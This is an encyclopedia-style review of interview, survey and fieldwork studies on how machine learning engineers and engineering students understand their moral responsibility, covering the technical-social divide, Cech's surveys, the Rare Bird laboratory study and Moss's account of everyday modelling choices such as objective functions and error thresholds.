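# Ethnographic studies of how machine learning engineers understand their moral responsibility

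## What the studies ask and how they are done

In ethnographic studies of machine learning engineers, most of them published since 2019, anthropologists, sociologists and computing researchers interview and observe the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The researchers study what these people think they are morally responsible for and where they think their responsibility ends.

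*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022), a study of 27 AI engineers, describes an interview that illustrates this kind of research. The engineer, who worked on machine translation, began by apologising that his project was "very simple" and would not be much help to research on ethics. He had combined existing components into demonstrations and benchmarks (standard tests, here of speed and accuracy) for other developers to use. He knew that translations can be biased, but he had not written the underlying software and did not take full responsibility for it. He expected any engineer who used his work to know about bias already, and he thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". He seemed to Widder and Nafus to be stating facts rather than making an excuse.

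The engineer may have described his position accurately. The client decides where a translation service runs and who depends on it, and he had no say in that. But on Widder and Nafus's reading, he did have some choice about which components to use and whether to check them first. The main disagreement in this literature is whether engineers like him describe their position accurately or have learned to see it too narrowly.

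### How a model is built, and by whom

A machine learning system is software that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Someone first decides what the system should predict or produce. Others collect the data, and people often label it by hand, for example by marking which photographs contain a pedestrian. Engineers run a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until its outputs fit the examples well enough. They test the model on data held back from training, build it into a product and watch how it behaves in use. *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024), a study of 22 practitioners, draws on a standard division of this work into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment.

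Most researchers prefer the word "practitioner" for anyone whose job includes building AI systems, because these people hold many different roles. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams, including data collectors, machine learning engineers, product managers (who decide what a product should do), user researchers and a chief executive.

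A single system can also pass through several organisations. Widder and Nafus give the example of a camera system that detects people at the perimeter of a power plant. It might start as published academic research, which open-source developers then turn into a free, ready-trained model. A contractor trains that model further to work with the plant's equipment, and the plant's staff may adapt it again. *What's my role?* (2024), which deals with safety-critical systems, adds data suppliers, project managers, operators, investors and regulators to the parties involved. Few of these people ever meet, and the academic may never learn that the plant uses the research.

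### Responsibility, accountability and many hands

Moral responsibility means being answerable for the effects of one's work, whether past or future. Suppose a hospital installs an engineer's translation software and it garbles a patient's instructions. Backward-looking responsibility concerns who is to blame for the harm, or who owes the patient an apology or a remedy. Forward-looking responsibility concerns who ought to test the software on medical text before the next patient relies on it. A person can have one kind of responsibility without the other. An engineer who joined the company last week is not to blame for the garbled instructions, but may well have a duty to prevent a repetition.

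People are accountable when someone else can demand an explanation from them and act on the answer. An engineer can feel responsible without being asked for an explanation, and a compliance officer may have to sign for a system without any power to change it. Researchers do not always distinguish accountability from responsibility. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, use both terms for much the same thing. They also deliberately left "ethics" undefined so that the 21 Australian practitioners they interviewed would supply their own meaning. This is sensible for learning how people talk, but it means that two participants who both accept "ethical responsibility" may be accepting different things.

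The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980: so many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes a recent version, in which several roles, teams or levels of management share responsibility and accountability weakens until no single person is answerable for a bad outcome. The problem covers two difficulties. Sometimes one person caused the harm, but outsiders cannot find out who. In other cases everyone's contribution is known, but each is too small or too innocent to deserve the blame.

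Despite both difficulties, someone may still have had a duty beforehand. *What's my role?* reports that Thompson's own remedies are forward-looking and involve creating additional oversight bodies and giving conflicting responsibilities to different parties. Practitioners disagree about what the layering of AI systems implies for responsibility. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study of how people make sense of AI, one participant described current systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits" and thought that this spread responsibility out. Others, including some developers, held developers responsible on the grounds that only they know how the system works.

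Another recurring idea in the literature is the technical-social divide, the belief that technical work can be separated from its social and moral effects and that engineers are responsible only for the technical part. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems meant to detect human trafficking. Such a system needs indicators, which developers may take from the wording of online escort advertisements, but the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. Choosing an indicator looks like a routine decision about data, but it also determines whom the police may come to suspect, so the technical work is hard to separate from its social effects. Do-Ngoc and Carmel observe that developers often treat such choices as technical, while someone else assesses the ethics separately or after the system is built.

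Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how social arrangements and technical work shape each other, mostly reject the divide between the social and the technical. Widder and Nafus, following the sociologist Bruno Latour, call it a fallacy. This position affects how researchers interpret what engineers tell them. Orr and Davis, for example, assume that humans remain responsible however much the technology contributes. If an engineer tells them that a learning system partly escapes its makers' control, they count that as one more way of distributing responsibility, though another engineer might call it a correct account of how such systems behave.

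### What each method can show

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest inventory of the evidence. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for its work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Deng and colleagues began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases, followed citations in both directions and ended with 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners, the latest from August 2025. The field is young; they found two papers from 2019 and 49 from 2024. The reviewers are also to some extent describing their own field, since all nine have published papers that meet their criteria, and five work at Microsoft Research.

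Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Most of these interviews are semi-structured, so the researcher brings a list of topics and follows up freely. Orr and Davis interviewed each person for 48 minutes on average. They asked first about the person's current projects and routine, then about fairness and ethics in that work, and last about ethical problems in AI generally. Afterwards they sorted the transcripts into themes. Interviews are good for learning how people reason, which words they use and what they consider part of their job. They cannot show how common a view is, because researchers do not choose participants at random, and 27 people would be too few even if they did.

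Surveys, which 28 of the papers used, are better suited to counting. They had 201 respondents on average, though the sizes varied enormously. Surveys can also put the same questions to different groups. According to Deng and colleagues, a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues found that the American public gave transparency, accountability and privacy a higher priority than AI practitioners did. Holstein and colleagues combined interviews with a survey. They interviewed first, wrote survey questions from the themes that came up, and analysed answers from 267 practitioners to see how widely the themes held. They reached those respondents through personal contacts and online forums, so their percentages describe the people who answered and not the profession.

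Another 26 papers used workshops, usually with about a dozen people. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which the researcher watches people at their own work and questions them as they go, and two ran controlled experiments. An experiment is the most direct way to find out what causes what. To learn whether an ethics course changes how engineers handle a biased dataset, for example, a company needs to give the course to a random subset of engineers and compare what they do with what the others do. Because the corpus has only two experiments, almost every statement about why engineers think as they do rests on their own explanations or on the researcher's interpretation.

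Ethnography in the strict sense means spending long periods among the people one studies, observing what they do as well as asking what they think. Deng and colleagues include ethnographies but do not count them separately, and they call for more of them. By this standard, much of the research on engineers' moral outlook is interview research that aims to be ethnographic. *Key points for an ethnography of AI* (2024), a commentary by anthropologists, lists three requirements for sound fieldwork: commitment to the field site, trust between researcher and participants, and attention to what is subtle, ambiguous or conspicuously missing. The last is nearly impossible in an interview, because an interviewer who asks about a subject has already raised it. A researcher who sits through a month of planning meetings can notice that nobody mentions the people a system will affect.

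Long observation also reveals things that participants would not think to report. In a 2024 doctoral thesis, Rattay followed one team over an extended period as it tried to fit ethics toolkits into its technical routine, and traced the moral stress this caused in the team's daily work. Moral stress is the strain on people who are supposed to act ethically but lack the means or authority to do so. However, studies this long can cover only a few teams. A single team may be unusual, its members may behave differently with a researcher in the room, and the company has to agree to the visit.

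### How far to trust the answers

Orr and Davis acknowledge that the practitioners who agreed to an interview probably differ from those who refused. Most likely, the volunteers are more interested in ethics. All 21 participants in their study regarded ethics as a critical element of the work, which is unlikely to be true of the whole workforce. Recruitment through acquaintances adds to the problem. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found six of their 14 participants through professional connections and five more through referrals from earlier interviewees. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had attracted bad press, and these teams have had more reason than most to think about fairness.

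Because participants chose to be interviewed, the studies probably overstate how much practitioners think about ethics. They are less likely to overstate how many regard harm as someone else's job, because colleagues who declined the interview are unlikely to feel more responsible than those who accepted. Participants also tend to say what sounds good, so their praise for an employer's values is weak evidence about the employer. One engineer in Widder and Nafus's study said that he had no time in his working week to think about responsible AI and that nobody above him had told him to. This is stronger evidence, because few people would invent it to make a good impression.

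Company secrecy also removes detail from the evidence. Holstein and colleagues report that many people they approached declined. Some feared that their company's name would leak to the press, others that they would reveal trade secrets, and some distrusted researchers who had made their names by criticising products from outside. To encourage participation, the team promised to destroy the recordings and let participants review any direct quotation before publication. Orr and Davis also found people reluctant to discuss particular systems, and they kept personal and professional details vague to protect participants. As a result, readers often learn what a practitioner thinks about AI ethics in general, but much less about what that practitioner did when a problem came up on a specific project.

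Even a frank participant can be wrong about their own conduct. Holstein and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by asking about particular episodes, such as a time when the team discovered unfairness in its product, and by interviewing several people from the same team where possible. In their first round of interviews, some product managers initially reported no fairness problems, then realised after a few follow-up questions that they had met some, so the questions changed their answers. Only observation can show whether a concern comes up when no researcher raises it, but observation is also difficult, and one attempt to observe ethics in engineering laboratories failed.

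The samples are also narrow. Deng and colleagues count 130 of 161 papers with participants in the United States, 62 with participants in the United Kingdom or elsewhere in Europe, and nine with participants in Asia. (Their review later gives the share of studies that recruited participants in the United States as 38.42 per cent, which does not match the 130 papers, but the country ranks first on either figure.) These figures count papers, not individual participants. *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* is an exception, with 14 of its 22 practitioners in the Global South. Men are the majority in almost every study, and all but one of Widder and Nafus's 27 participants identified as men. Law and local custom influence what practitioners notice, so findings from Seattle or London may not hold in Shenzhen or Bangalore.

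Most of the 161 papers are about older predictive models, such as those that score loan applications, rather than generative models, which produce text and images. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative models. They want researchers to go into the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, and name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. But they warn that access to the people who do the work remains a serious constraint.

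## How training separates technical work from social questions

Most of the engineers in these studies had already left university when they were interviewed, so their answers cannot show when they began to think of their work as merely technical. The evidence on that comes from older fieldwork in AI laboratories and from studies of engineering students and university researchers, few of whom worked on machine learning.

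### What counted as work in the early AI laboratories

In the 1980s and 1990s the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, whose parents worked in computing, did long fieldwork among people who built expert systems, programs meant to imitate a specialist such as a doctor. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules and coded the rules into the program.

In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe reported that knowledge engineers used the word "work" selectively. They counted writing code and solving problems, but tended to leave out the meetings, teaching and running of the laboratory that also took up their time. They were just as selective when they studied the specialists whose knowledge they were putting into programs. A doctor explaining a diagnosis, for example, will mention symptoms and test results but perhaps not the nurse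 who passed on what the family had said. If the knowledge engineer relies on the explanation alone, the program will omit the nurse's part.

Expert systems tended to fail abruptly on cases outside their narrow subject, which people in the field called falling off the "knowledge cliff". The builders regarded this as a purely technical problem. Forsythe argued that the builders' tacit assumptions were partly responsible, because they had recorded only some of what the specialists did. If so, treating the work as purely technical also made the technology worse.

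According to *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020), Forsythe also observed that many knowledge engineers were white, middle-class Western men, whose interests and perspectives became part of the systems they built. She expected people with other perspectives to "find their voices muted" as society came to rely on such machines.

One objection is that Forsythe looked too narrowly at the engineers. Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that any formal scheme for representing knowledge commits its user to assumptions about what exists and how to reason, so some of the narrowness may have come from the tools. But the engineers also left meetings out of their accounts of their own day, and the tools cannot explain that omission because the engineers gave those accounts in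 ordinary English.

Forsythe studied these people after they had trained, so her fieldwork does not show whether they learned this outlook as students or already had it before university. Finding out would require a study that follows students over time.

### Concern for the public during an engineering degree

For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech surveyed 326 American engineering students from their first year of university until 18 months after graduation. More than half were at MIT. The others attended Olin College, which teaches only engineering; Smith College, a women's college; or the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, a large public university.

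Cech asked the students to rate how important three public concerns are to a successful career: an engineer's professional and ethical duties, understanding the consequences of technology, and knowing how people use machines. They also rated how important four social goals, such as helping others in need, were to them personally. Cech combined these four ratings into a scale of "social consciousness".

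Concern fell on all of these measures. The size of the decline is clearest in an earlier analysis by Cech (2010), in *Trained to Disengage?*, which covers 245 students at the same four colleges who started in engineering and stayed in it. The career items run from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important), and the later ratings come from the third year. For the personal items, the later ratings come from the fourth year. (The paper gives the top of the personal scale as 4 in one place and 5 in another.)

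| Item | First year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career: professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Career: understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Career: understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Personal: improving society | 3.32 | 3.24 | −0.08 |
| Personal: being active in the community | 2.87 | 2.68 | −0.19 |
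| Personal: promoting racial understanding | 2.59 | 2.20 | −0.39 |
| Personal: helping others in need | 3.11 | 2.89 | −0.22 |

The students became less concerned, though their belief in professional and ethical responsibilities barely changed. The value they put on knowing how people use machines fell most, and it is hard to act responsibly towards users without that knowledge. An engineer can apparently keep believing in ethics while losing interest in the facts that would show where an ethical problem lies. Cech made a similar point to eCampus News (2014), saying that graduates know about public welfare but consider it irrelevant when they design something. Some engineering students disputed her findings, citing their own experience.

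It is less certain whether the degree causes the decline. Students rated how much their programme emphasised various subjects, on a scale from 1 to 4. In the 2010 analysis, first-year students gave foundations in mathematics and science an average of 3.73, and ethical and social issues 2.81. In the 2014 study, students who saw more emphasis on ethical and social issues later scored higher on all four welfare measures. In the 2010 paper, Cech calls the relation between emphasis and belief causal, which is more than the data can support. Both ratings come from the same student, and a student who cares about ethics may notice more of it in the course. The statistical models also account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how much students changed, even with gender and college included.

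In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, Cech found little difference in students' beliefs about public welfare across four colleges, even though two of them, Olin and Smith, had set out to teach engineering in a new way. She suggests that new programmes move back towards the usual pattern because they need accreditation and recognition from the profession. Graduates who took engineering jobs did not regain their earlier concern for public welfare.

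Cech did not survey students of other subjects, who may lose some of their idealism at the same age. In remarks published by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, she accepted that the growing cynicism of young adults might explain the decline, but said it would be just as worrying if engineering education did nothing to counteract it. That is a reasonable case for reform even if the degree is not the cause. A 2015 study by Garibay offers some independent support for her original view. It found that students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics came to regard working for social change as less important to their careers than other students did.

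### Three beliefs that keep social questions out

Cech traces the decline to a "culture of disengagement", which rests on three beliefs:

- **Depoliticisation** is the belief that social and cultural concerns are irrelevant to "real" engineering, and that engineers can and should set them aside.
- **Technical/social dualism** is the technical-social divide with a ranking added: social skills are worth less than technical ones.
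- **Meritocratic ideology** is the belief that success comes from talent, training and motivation, and that people who fail lack these.

The third belief, meritocracy, has the least obvious connection with engineering. Suppose a team is building a model to decide who gets a loan. An engineer who accepts the dualism may leave interviews with rejected applicants to a colleague with "softer" skills. Depoliticisation makes the question of who ought to get credit seem out of place in a design meeting. If the engineer also believes that people's finances reflect their effort, a model that rejects most applicants from a poor district looks accurate and doesn't seem unjust.

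Cech's survey measured concern for public welfare and the emphasis of the programmes. The three beliefs are her interpretation of why the two are related. That interpretation is plausible, and other researchers have taken it up, but the survey had no questions about the beliefs that could test it.

### How a computing course teaches the separation

Computer science students learn abstraction, which means hiding the details of one part of a program so that a programmer can work on another part without thinking about them. No one could write large programs without it. In *Infrastructures of Abstraction* (2019), James Malazita and Korryn Resetar argue that students also take abstraction as a general lesson about what they need to know, and that they learn to set politics aside along with the other details.

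In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe how a single assignment can separate technical work from social questions. All three are graduate students working on AI, and they used autoethnography, in which researchers analyse their own experience. They recorded 16 hours of discussion among themselves over six months and used it to write three accounts in a shared voice.

In an assignment for an introductory data science course, students used medical records to build a model that scored people's insurance risk. The instructions told them to delete anyone whose data lay too far from the norm, because such cases were noise and would make the model worse. Raman and colleagues recognised themselves among the people they were deleting. Students then answered a discussion question about who was being dropped, which included a note that the model might work less well for those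 people. Everyone carried on with the same reduced data. A program marked the assignment, so students had nobody to argue with. The final project ranked students by how well their models predicted a hidden dataset, and they could use any method.

Deciding whose records to delete is one of many moral choices in ordinary model building, and there can be good reasons for deleting a record, such as a typing error in a patient's age. Raman and colleagues criticise the course for giving no guidance on when to delete records and no marks for thinking about it, though they do not object to abstraction as such. The course did include ethics, but students learn what matters partly from what earns marks, and here the answer to the ethical question could not change the work.

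This account is limited evidence. The three writers came together because they felt out of place in AI research, and a classmate might remember the assignment as a sensible exercise that included a thoughtful question. Their account shows how a course can teach students to separate technical work from social questions, but not how many courses do.

### The Rare Bird study

Cech's work led Lee, Gans and colleagues (2019) to plan a study, *Ethics as a rare bird*, in which they would observe how engineers deal with ethical questions during a project and then help them do it better. They chose a university laboratory of about 70 people working mainly in materials and mechanical engineering. The study didn't cover machine learning, but it is one of the few attempts to observe engineers' ethics in daily practice instead of asking them about it.

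One researcher observed the laboratory for three months. She came every day in the first week and about once a week after that, with extra visits for meetings and training sessions, and recorded 19 interactions. The laboratory seemed a good place to observe because people talked freely. One morning the professor, on his way to get coffee, asked a student how the work was going, and soon several people had gathered round the student's screen to argue about the results.

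In three months she heard no discussion of ethics. One team was developing an electronic device to connect to the human nervous system, which would eventually have to be tested on people. The team members knew this but did not talk about it, or about what the device might cost patients. They talked a good deal about how to explain the device to doctors, because they feared that doctors who did not understand it would be hard to work with. When another group presented an idea for gene editing, the audience asked many questions, all about the technology and its applications.

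Lee and colleagues tried two ways of drawing out ethical discussion, which they compared to a rare, shy bird. They first interviewed 15 volunteers, asking what they were doing, why, how else they could do it, and whom it might affect, without mentioning ethics. Six people said they did the work out of personal interest, and others gave professional or practical reasons. Most could think of no other way to do it, or did not answer. They said the work might affect researchers, funders, companies and consumers. Most said that the project would eventually help people, but only after the interviewer had steered them towards ethics. By the researchers' count, only one person, a business associate rather than an engineer, raised an ethical issue unprompted. He said that managers' decisions sometimes put engineers in an uncomfortable position.

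The researchers then surveyed the laboratory about values and responsibility and invited six of its most influential members to discuss the results. All led teams, and half had worked in industry. They talked willingly and seriously for an hour. They agreed that engineers often cannot be held responsible, because they work to a set of targets and know only what they need for their own part. "They're not being told," one of them said. They thought responsibility belonged to managers, who make the final decisions. But they thought engineers had one important choice, whether to work for a company at all, since taking the job meant approving of its aims.

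This resembles the position of the machine translation engineer in Widder and Nafus's study, and it may well be accurate for a junior engineer in a large company. It fits the six speakers less well, because they ran projects in an open laboratory where anyone could join a conversation. They were presumably describing engineers elsewhere. The survey may also have influenced them, since three of its six statements on responsibility gave reasons why engineers are not responsible, and only one said that they should be.

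### Absent or unrecognised?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the engineers cared about ethics but did not see it as relevant to their daily work. The ease of the group discussion supports this, since people who were indifferent to the subject or afraid of it would probably have said less. Ethics may instead have been part of their work all along, in forms the observer did not count.

Lee and colleagues say they understand ethics broadly, as something that happens whenever values affect a decision, but they report an absence of explicit discussion of ethical issues. Safety rules kept the study's observer out of some rooms for much of the time, and graduate students trained undergraduates on the equipment before letting them join a project. Both practices protect people, even if nobody calls them ethics. The talk about explaining the device to doctors may have been partly about patients' safety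 as well as smooth collaboration. Lee and colleagues also write that none of the engineers mentioned ethical considerations in the interviews, but their summary of the answers contradicts this. One interviewee, asked about other ways to do the work, said there were few because of the "ethical limitation" on implanting a device in the body, and so treated ethics as a limit on the design, much like the strength of a material.

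The observer also saw only a small part of what happened in the laboratory, and could easily have missed a private conversation about testing on people. The same research group had found a more complicated, largely implicit understanding of ethics in earlier studies of undergraduate design teams. The researchers accept that their methods may have limited what they found this time.

Both readings are probably right about different things. Concern for safety and for the rules on human subjects was very likely built into procedures that nobody needed to discuss. Wider questions, such as who could afford the device or how people might misuse gene editing, do not appear at all, and laboratory safety procedures would not cover them. Similarly, in Cech's figures, belief in professional responsibility holds steady while interest in how people use the technology falls. To test this properly, an observer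 would have to decide beforehand what counts as ethics when nobody uses the word, for example by recording each time a team accepts extra work or expense to reduce a risk to someone outside the laboratory.

### Whether today's students differ

Cech's students entered university in the early 2000s, long before most people had knowingly used a machine learning system. There is little evidence so far on whether today's students, who have grown up with public arguments about AI, think differently, and hardly any of it concerns computing students. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) still rely on Cech and the Rare Bird study to describe engineering culture in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, an account of ethics workshops at Google, although neither was a study of computing.

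The largest recent survey, *Defining a Successful Engineering Career* (Frye and Streiner, 2026), reuses Cech's three career questions and analyses answers collected from 1,675 first-year engineering students in the United States, China and the Netherlands between 2021 and 2024. American students rated all three items highest, followed by Chinese and then Dutch students. Students who had studied ethics within a technical course rated all three higher than those who had not, while a general ethics or philosophy course made no detectable difference. This association doesn't establish whether ethics teaching works, but it fits the idea that students take ethics more seriously when it is part of the technical work.

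Frye and Streiner surveyed only first-year students, so their results cannot show whether concern still falls during the degree. Most of their American responses, 1,040 of 1,122, also came from a single school, the University of Pittsburgh. Cech studied only students at American colleges, and the differences between countries suggest that her findings may not apply elsewhere.

Wilson and Bowen (2025), in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System*, also question how far those findings extend. They describe Cech's four colleges as mostly white and wealthy, and cite research suggesting that students of colour in scientific and technical subjects place more value on working for social change. They planned to ask engineering students at five California State University campuses Cech's questions every year from autumn 2025. About half of the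 students in that system receive federal grants for low-income families. Students who started that autumn will not normally graduate until 2029.

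## Moral choices inside everyday model building

Working engineers make choices much like the one in Raman and colleagues' data science assignment, where students deleted the records of unusual patients. They decide what a model should predict, which data it should learn from, what number training should improve and which mistakes are acceptable. These decisions affect people the engineers will never meet, but they look like ordinary technical work, and usually nobody asks the engineers to discuss them.

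*The Objective Function* (Moss, 2021), a dissertation by an anthropologist, gives the fullest observational account of such decisions. It draws on 21 months of fieldwork between 2017 and 2019. For 12 of those months, Moss worked as a technical writer and member of the research team at a small machine learning laboratory in Brooklyn, which the dissertation calls Over the Horizon. The laboratory advised companies and sold them quarterly reports on new techniques. Moss also visited training bootcamps, went to conferences and interviewed practitioners in New York and San Francisco.

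The sociologist Isak Engdahl studied how work gets done in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video. *Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025) draws on 36 interviews, a month in an American university laboratory, and 14 months following a group of universities and a large technology company as they built a shared dataset. Engdahl did not set out to study ethics, so the participants are less likely than most in this literature to have volunteered because ethics interested them.

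### Choosing the problem

Each report at Over the Horizon explained one technique and came with a working demonstration. To pick the technique, everyone in the laboratory nominated candidates, researched them and presented their favourites. The group then cut the list to a few finalists, and the researcher whose turn it was to write the report made the final choice. In the round that Moss joined, the winner was multi-task learning, in which one model learns two or more related tasks at once. It won because companies had recently started using it and it worked easily with newer programming tools.

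The researchers started with a technique and only then looked for a problem that would show it off. They dropped an idea about online product reviews and settled on a model that would read a newspaper article and guess which section it came from and whether the newspaper was a tabloid or a broadsheet. As Moss became more involved in the reports, the job came to include researching the business case and ethical implications of techniques that the laboratory had already chosen to write about.

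Starting with a tool and then looking for a use for it matters more when the tool scores people than when it sorts newspaper articles, because a misfiled article harms nobody. A team that works in this order may never ask whether the people it scores have a problem that the tool would solve.

In a short essay for the website CaMP Anthropology, Moss concludes more broadly that machine learning tends to preserve the power of courts, hospitals and banks, because researchers choose questions that extend that power and leave it unchallenged. The newspaper project is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the claim is plausible where clients pay for the work. A bank can commission a model to predict which borrowers will default, while borrowers can hardly commission one to identify which banks overcharge. Moss also says that the people at Over the Horizon reflected on their work unusually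 openly, and that people on more routine projects don't ask such questions.

### Data and labels

The newspaper model needed labelled examples to learn from. The researchers downloaded tens of thousands of articles and had to decide which newspapers were tabloids. They asked each other whether the distinction was "real, or just in our heads". The lead researcher thought perhaps the decision "shouldn't be made by us" and wanted an outside authority. The team eventually consulted academic work on the press.

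Moss regards this as typical. Researchers try to keep their own judgement out of the product, often by leaving the judging to someone else. To label photographs, for example, they commonly pay pieceworkers through an online platform. Several workers label the same picture, the researchers pool the answers, and workers can lose their pay for answers judged incorrect. The resulting labels look objective but still rest on the workers' opinions.

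Handing over a decision can also be responsible. The lead researcher had noticed the limits of the team's knowledge, and media scholars know more about tabloids than machine learning researchers do. Sending a difficult judgement to whoever will make it most cheaply is harder to defend, as is leaving no record that anyone made a judgement.

The team also worried about sections with few articles. A model trained on few lifestyle articles will predict "lifestyle" too rarely and misclassify more of those articles. At about the same time, outside researchers were showing that face recognition systems trained on too few faces from minority groups made more mistakes on those groups. This is the same technical problem with much worse consequences. Engineers who know how to look for an underrepresented newspaper section already have most of the skill needed to look for an underrepresented group of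 people.

Leaving data out is also a choice. One company that Over the Horizon advised proposed to avoid racial and gender discrimination by not collecting information about race or gender. Moss asked how the company would know that it had succeeded. A model can still treat groups differently by relying on details that correlate with race, such as postcode, and nobody can check for this without the information the company planned not to collect. But people may not want a company to hold that information. The company could reasonably have decided either way, but each option carried a risk to its users.

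The dataset that Engdahl followed was a benchmark, which researchers use to compare models. It consisted of everyday activities filmed from the point of view of the person doing them. The group needed standards for which activities to include, how to record them, how annotators should describe them and how to score the models. Even after writing them, people had to keep working out what the standards meant, down to individual decisions about recording and annotation.

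These decisions matter morally because other teams will build models to do well on the benchmark. If nobody in the recordings cooks from a wheelchair, a model could score highly and still fail for someone who does. Engdahl describes the negotiation over the standards as part of holding a large project together, and does not discuss them in moral terms.

### What the model is trained to improve

An objective function expresses a model's goal mathematically, and training improves the function's value, usually by minimizing some measure of error. Markus, a senior researcher at Over the Horizon, told a meeting in 2018 that "your objective function is subjective". According to Moss, Markus meant this seriously and added that the more fully you describe your objective, the easier it is to automate everything else. Engineers like Markus know that a person chooses the goal, but once someone has written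 it as a formula, the rest of the work can proceed as if the choice were settled.

Moss uses parole to illustrate the difficulty. Managers ask engineers to rank prisoners by the danger they would pose to the community. No dataset records danger, and the managers may not have defined it. The engineers have records of who was arrested again after release, so they train the model to predict re-arrest. But re-arrest depends partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop, and its likelihood differs by race. The model can get better at predicting re-arrest without getting better at predicting danger. Someone must then decide how high a prisoner must rank before the board refuses parole, and the engineers may not know whether whoever sets this cutoff wants to release more prisoners or fewer.

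Budgets sometimes determine what a model is built to predict. For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe in 2022 who work on fairness in AI. They did not observe them at work. A professor in Italy described a project with a bank to score borrowers fairly. The team could have built separate models to predict default within six months and within a year, so that each user could pick the period that suited them. The period matters to borrowers because someone whose job ends in nine months is a good risk over six months and a worse one over a year. But the bank's budget would not cover building and maintaining several models.

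Many engineers also practise on problems whose goals other people have set. In public contests, the organisers supply the data, the task and the scoring method, and contestants compete for the best score. Netflix, for example, offered a million dollars to the team that could best predict how viewers would rate films. Contestants saw viewers and films mostly as code numbers, and the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates of the same size alike. Moss argues that such contests separate building a model from choosing the problem. An engineer can become very good at them without ever choosing a goal.

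### Which errors to accept

Treating all errors alike does little harm when the subject is films, but in medicine it can lead to deaths. In an invented example, a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 are ill. A model gives each person a score, and an engineer sets the cut-off above which the clinic calls people back for more tests. Setting A has a low cut-off and setting B has a high one.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
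|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 180 | 140 |
| Ill people missed | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms | 980 | 196 |
| All errors | 1,000 | 256 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 97.4% |

Accuracy is the share of all 10,000 people whom the model classifies correctly. An engineer who goes by accuracy will choose setting B, which misses 40 more patients than setting A but raises 784 fewer false alarms. That is 19.6 fewer false alarms for each additional missed patient, so A is better only if missing a patient is worse than raising 19.6 false alarms.

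Choosing by accuracy means treating a missed patient as no worse than a false alarm, which hardly anyone believes. A model that called nobody back would be more accurate than both settings, at 98.0 per cent, because it would be right about all 9,800 healthy people, but it would find no one who was ill.

An engineer can calculate the figure of 19.6, but not which side of it the clinic should be on. If the illness is deadly and the follow-up is a blood test, most people would choose A. If the illness progresses slowly and the follow-up is a risky operation, B may be the better choice. An engineer could fairly say that doctors and patients should decide, but they can only do so if the engineer shows them both settings. An engineer who reports only that the model is 97.4 per cent accurate has in effect decided for them.

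Engineers can easily do this without noticing. In explaining how to train a model to read handwritten numbers on cheques, Moss suggests a target of at least 97 per cent accuracy. That is a sensible way to set a goal for reading cheques, but in the clinic B would meet the target and A would fail it.

Fairness researchers have tried to express some of these choices mathematically, for example by comparing a model's decisions about different groups. Moss attended a conference tutorial that covered 21 definitions of fairness, partly to show that each contains its own values. Moss's main complaint is that these researchers usually take the position of the organisation making the decision. They ask whether a model hands out loans in a way that a bank could defend in court, but seldom whether a model should decide on loans at all.

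The reply Moss heard most often was that people are biased too. This is a good reply if the bank's only alternative is a prejudiced loan officer, because applicants will do better with the fairer of the two. But it depends on earlier decisions about what counts as a fair result and how bad each kind of mistake is, and people who are refused loans rarely have a say in either.

### How engineers judge their own choices

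In the university laboratory, Engdahl noticed that researchers used two informal words to judge one another's technical decisions. A "hack" was a quick fix that might work but was not robust. A "trick" was a clever, less obvious way around a hard problem. In one meeting, researchers used the idea of a hack to decide how to put a system together. So engineers often make value judgements about their models openly, but these two words are about the quality of the engineering.

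They also have to judge when they understand a model well enough. Nobody can read a large neural network's reasoning directly from the numbers inside it, so the researchers watched charts of the model's errors, looked at the images it produced and discussed the odd ones in meetings. According to Engdahl, they wanted to understand the model well enough to change something and run it again, not necessarily to find out why it behaved as it did. That standard is sensible for an experiment but may not be enough for a system that patients depend on, and one of the other groups Engdahl followed was working on radiation therapy.

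Karen Boyd's *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020) tested more directly whether engineers notice ethical problems. Boyd gave machine learning engineers a problem to solve and an unfamiliar set of face recognition data, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some also received a datasheet, a document that describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. The engineers with datasheets noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without.

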